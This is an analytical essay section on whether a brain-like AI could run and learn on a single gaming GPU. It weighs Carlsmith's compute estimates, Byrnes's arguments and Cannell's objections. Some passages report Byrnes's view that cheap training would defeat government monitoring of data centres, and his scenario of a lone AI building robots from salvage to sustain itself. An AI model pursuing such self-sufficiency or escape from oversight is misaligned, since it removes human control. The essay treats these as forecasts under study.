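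Growth in the total amount of work doesn't guarantee that data centres will make money. If their owners build for ten times today's work and get only four times, they will have far too many machines. Prices would then drop, and some of the companies that borrowed to build might fail. In that case, Srinivas's warning about wasted investment could be right.

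## Could a different kind of AI run and learn on a single machine?

The human brain thinks and learns on about 20 watts. Whether a desktop computer could do the same depends on how much computation the brain performs and whether anyone can work out how it learns.

### How much does a brain compute?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations a second would be enough to match people at any mental task, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Those numbers differ by a factor of a million, and neuroscientists don't agree on the answer.

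Carlsmith puts the most trust in a method that counts signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar number. Carlsmith guesses that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals wouldn't add much, though learning is a large source of uncertainty.

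The shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), also by Carlsmith, gives the ranges from the other methods.

| Method | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Count the signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up from the retina, using a simple model of edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scale up from the retina, using neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
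| Scale up from the part of the brain that handles vision | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Compare how fast brains and computers move information | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |
| Physical limit on computing with 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |

The vision estimate relies heavily on guesswork. A small image-recognition network needs about 10^9 operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed would take about 10^10 operations per second. Carlsmith then supposes that this task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, and that matching human quality would take 100 times as much computation. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for the whole brain, but Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up".

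The last row uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases at least one bit per operation, and usually many more. The figure isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain may not work through anything like ordinary arithmetic.

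### The brain and a gaming card

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the gaming card that Epoch AI used to measure how far local models lag, can do about 2 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. That is 20 times the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, a fifth of the 10^15 estimate, and a five-hundredth of the top. Judging by operations per second alone, one card might be enough, or it might take several hundred.

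Memory looks like a much bigger problem. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes. The card has 32 gigabytes, so more than 3,000 cards would be needed. Reading 100 terabytes once, at the card's 1.8 terabytes a second, would take almost a minute. Carlsmith warns that the estimates assume enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy. They therefore can't show which actual computer would be good enough.

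Power is the smallest problem. The card draws up to 575 watts, nearly 30 times as much as a brain, but running it for 24 hours costs less than $3 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Byrnes's argument for a single card

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks one gaming computer would probably be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he considers a time three years after people have learned how to build an AI system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% chance that a computer with an RTX 4090, the 5090's predecessor, could run such a system at human speed.

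Byrnes starts by treating the brain's computation as an upper bound on what human-level intelligence requires, because a good engineer who understood the brain's method shouldn't need more. He doesn't expect the engineer to need vastly less either, because he thinks the brain's basic design is good. Leaving out functions such as smell might halve the amount.

He then takes the lower end of Carlsmith's numbers, with 10^14 synapses and one operation per signal. That gives at most 10^14 operations a second. He thinks the true figure could be about 100 times lower, because engineers would write the brain's method directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but takes far longer if it has to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, one programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to reproduce exactly a 1990 Super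 Nintendo console, which ran at about 3 megahertz. Rougher imitations played the same games on 25-megahertz computers.

These examples make a saving plausible, but they don't tell us its size. Byrnes says that he gives the factor of 100 without justification.

His answer to the memory problem is that the brain stores much less information than its synapses could hold. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold roughly 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount, and he thinks even that rate may be too high. An RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

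Byrnes later raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He says the change makes little difference to his conclusion. But 100 gigabytes would not fit on either gaming card, so if the true figure is close to the new limit, his single-card computer would have to fetch much of its knowledge from slower memory.

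### Learning from scratch on the same machine

Byrnes expects the system to need little computation for learning as well as for running. Raising a child to become a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. He cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, that the same ratio for AI, between training a system and running it for a year, might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference beyond saying that the methods differ.

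In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from June 2025, he goes further, guessing that one consumer card would be enough to train a human-level system from random starting weights. He puts the computation needed for training at a thousandth of that used for language models in 2022. He also expects training to take only a couple of weeks, because developers would spread the work over many chips.

One machine can't quite meet both of those expectations. The table shows how long an RTX 5090 would take at full speed, for three guesses about the total computation. The first guess is a thousandth of the computation used to train PaLM, one of Google's largest models of 2022. The other two are based on 20 years of brain activity.

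| Basis of the guess | Total operations | Time on one card | Cards needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of PaLM | 2.5 × 10^21 | 4.5 months | 10 |
| 20 years at Byrnes's limit of 10^14 a second | 6.3 × 10^22 | 10 years | 250 |
| 20 years at Carlsmith's 10^15 a second | 6.3 × 10^23 | 95 years | 2,500 |

Even the amount of computation in the last row is modest by today's standards, close to what volunteers used to train Covenant-72B over the internet. But few people would wait ten years for a system to learn on a desktop computer. Developers would probably train the first such systems on a few hundred rented chips, then copy them onto single machines, where they could go on learning.

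### What Byrnes thinks would follow

If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train very powerful AI, and watching the largest data centres would help governments only slightly. He also thinks progress would be sudden. Once the method did anything impressive, he expects developers would need between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most two calendar years, to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. His rough guess is that all this might happen in 5 to 25 years.

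Low computing needs would also change the debate about upkeep. Byrnes imagines a single AI system on an otherwise empty Earth, with a solar panel and one robot body. It builds a second robot from salvaged car parts, and the two build more. He admits that the story "basically falls apart" if controlling each robot takes 10,000 high-end chips. If each robot needed only one, the AI would have plenty of chips to salvage, but Lee's doubts about hands and elbow motors would still apply.

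### Why hasn't anyone found it?

Critics ask why companies haven't already discovered such a cheap and powerful method, since it would be worth a fortune. Byrnes's main reply is that the cortex exists and nobody can yet explain how it works, so researchers must be missing something about learning. He accepts that large, sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof may look simple once someone finds it.

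The reply shows that there is something to discover, but gives little indication of when it will be discovered. Byrnes himself notes that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't produced a theory of the cortex that anyone could turn into a useful program. His argument is equally consistent with a discovery next year and with many more decades of failure.

A child may learn quickly only because hundreds of millions of years of natural selection tuned the brain, in which case engineers might have to repeat that search with enormous computers. Byrnes answers that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. He adds that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, and that people with the same kind of brain went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which evolution never prepared them for. He expects a small team to find the remaining settings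 by trial and error.

The size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but even a simple design can be very hard to find. The point about farming and rockets is more persuasive, because it suggests that evolution produced a general way of learning instead of tuning the brain separately for each skill.

### Would the first versions need a data centre?

A method that ends up running on one card might need thousands at first, because early versions of a technology tend to waste resources and engineers may take years to make them efficient. Byrnes replies that researchers run many more experiments on small groups of chips than on giant ones, so a university or a start-up could well find the method first and develop it on whatever chips it has.

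Byrnes defends this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, partly in response to criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who expects slower progress. He argues that engineers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start using a new method. He draws on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tested the main improvements of 2012 to 2023 on small models. Together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold. Byrnes estimates that better learning methods have added perhaps another factor of ten since the transformer and its best settings were found, and that much of the remaining progress came from better data and from larger training runs, which increased the transformer's advantage.

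If a brain-like method needed neither huge datasets nor huge training runs, engineers would have less to improve slowly. But this history begins with the transformer, which replaced a network design that researchers had been using for about 20 years. The first brain-like system to show promise might resemble that older design, and a better one might come later, as the transformer did. Byrnes also estimates that a hasty first program might run 20 times slower than a well-optimised one. That alone would mean using 20 cards instead of one, which is too many for a desk but far fewer than in a large data centre. He calls the comparison weak evidence either way, and says he has never trained a language model.

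### Memory may run out before arithmetic

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, made the most detailed technical objection in the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post. He accepts the figure of 10^14 signals a second, but thinks a graphics chip would process them inefficiently. Only a few synapses are active at any moment, and they are scattered across the brain. Graphics chips are fast only when they multiply large, full blocks of numbers, so most of their operations would be wasted on zeroes. Cannell estimates that they would need about 10^17 operations a second.

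Memory bandwidth would also be a problem. A chip running one mind can't use batching, so it has to fetch about one byte per operation. At 10^14 operations a second, that comes to 10^14 bytes a second, or 100 times what an RTX 4090 can read.

Byrnes replied that the brain's knowledge would compress to a much smaller size. Cannell answers that compressed knowledge takes more arithmetic to use, because the computer has to work through most of the file to find anything. The brain may have so many synapses because storing knowledge uncompressed lets it look things up with little computation.

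Byrnes and Cannell tested whether the brain uses extra synapses to save arithmetic by comparing it with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If it does, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3 for a similar thought. Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10^11 operations and the brain's language areas about ten times as many. Cannell estimated about 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain, a range too wide to show a difference. Both calculations assume that producing one token is like thinking for a third of a second, and nobody knows whether that is a fair comparison.

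Learning makes Cannell's objection stronger. Byrnes now accepts that a brain may need much more capacity than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to track many half-formed ideas that mostly turn out to be wrong. He guesses that these matter less than 1% of the time. If he is wrong, a desktop computer might run such a system but lack the memory for it to learn. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he lists a need for 10 to 100 terabytes of memory among the most likely ways his estimate could be wrong. He is more worried that researchers will miss one of the brain's methods and make up for it with far more computation.

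### Chips that keep the weights beside the arithmetic

Different hardware could reduce the bandwidth problem. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, store weights next to the circuits that use them and compute only when a signal arrives.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to one of these chips. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as ordinary language models on a small Nvidia chip while using half the energy. The model was less than a twentieth the size of an 8-billion-parameter laptop model. It also didn't learn from use, so the experiment is evidence for more efficient inference but not for brain-like learning.

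Taalas, a Canadian start-up, went further in February 2026 with a chip that has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. The company reports about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. An RTX 5090 running the same model at 4 bits couldn't exceed about 450, because it has to read 4 gigabytes of weights from memory for every token. But the Taalas chip can run only that model. Its owner can make small adjustments with LoRA, though a new generation of weights requires a new chip. A fast local machine built this way would depend even more on a factory and on whoever trained the model.

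### Very small models that solve puzzles

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) shows that a tiny network can solve difficult puzzles if it revises its answer many times. The network has only 7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a typical model that runs on a laptop. It makes a first attempt, updates a set of working notes, uses them to improve the attempt, and repeats the process.

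After training on 1,000 examples, one version solved 87% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles. Another scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Those scores were higher than those of several large language models of the time.

The network can't hold a conversation or write a program, and each version handles only the type of puzzle it has trained on. For ARC, the training data also included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers to those puzzles. The result is good evidence that some kinds of reasoning need very few weights. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that also require background knowledge, such as finding a mistake in a contract.

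In *The secret of lightness*, Sloan (2026), a novelist who also writes software, expects a model between these puzzle-solvers and today's largest models in size. Sloan thinks someone will eventually fit a model as good as the current best into about 30 billion parameters, and that a single idea developed in a garage could empty the data centres within a year. A model of that size already fits on a gaming card, so this wouldn't require new hardware. But like Srinivas's forecast, this one covers only running a model and leaves out the new work that data centres might take on.

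### If language models get there first

Many AI researchers expect language models to reach human-level ability before anyone works out how the brain learns. If they are right, the first systems able to do everything a person can would come from large data centres, even if later systems could run and learn on a single machine.

Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever pass his test, which is to start a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He believes they owe most of their ability to imitating human writing, and that a different method would be much better at working out things nobody has taught it. But *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't argue for his prediction, and language-model agents have taken on much longer jobs since he wrote it. Developers also train them on problems with checkable answers, where they can improve without a human example to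 copy.

Language models might also discover the brain-like method themselves. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools, like search engines and programming software, but doubts they will make the discovery alone. If they did, people would depend on data centres until the discovery and perhaps much less afterwards.

### Would it stay on one machine?

Even if a system could run and learn on one card, there would still be reasons to run it on many. A thousand copies working for a day would gain 2.7 years of experience between them. If someone could merge what they had learned, each copy would start the next day with all of it. *Foom & Doom 1* lists such merging among the ways a brain-like system could overtake people.

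The copies wouldn't need to be in the same building to be merged. At 100 megabits a second, sending 10 gigabytes of weights takes 13 minutes, and 100 gigabytes takes a little over two hours, so home computers could exchange updates overnight. The learning method doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows how well merging would work. DiLoCo already merges separately trained copies of language models, but the merged model's quality falls as the number of sites grows. Owners might refuse to share what their copy had learned about them.

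Batching would give data centres another advantage, but they would lose most of it if the system learned something different from each user. Even identical copies might benefit less from batching than today's models do. If each copy used only a few scattered synapses at a time, two copies would often need different weights, as two users of a mixture of experts do. Continuous personal learning is therefore the feature that would most favour a home machine.

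Byrnes also expects larger brain-like systems to be more capable than smaller ones, so if one card could match a person, a building with 100,000 cards could run either 100,000 such systems or a much cleverer one. A family could run a good assistant on a single computer, but a drug company that wanted 10,000 AI researchers for a week would have little reason to buy 10,000 computers when it could rent them.
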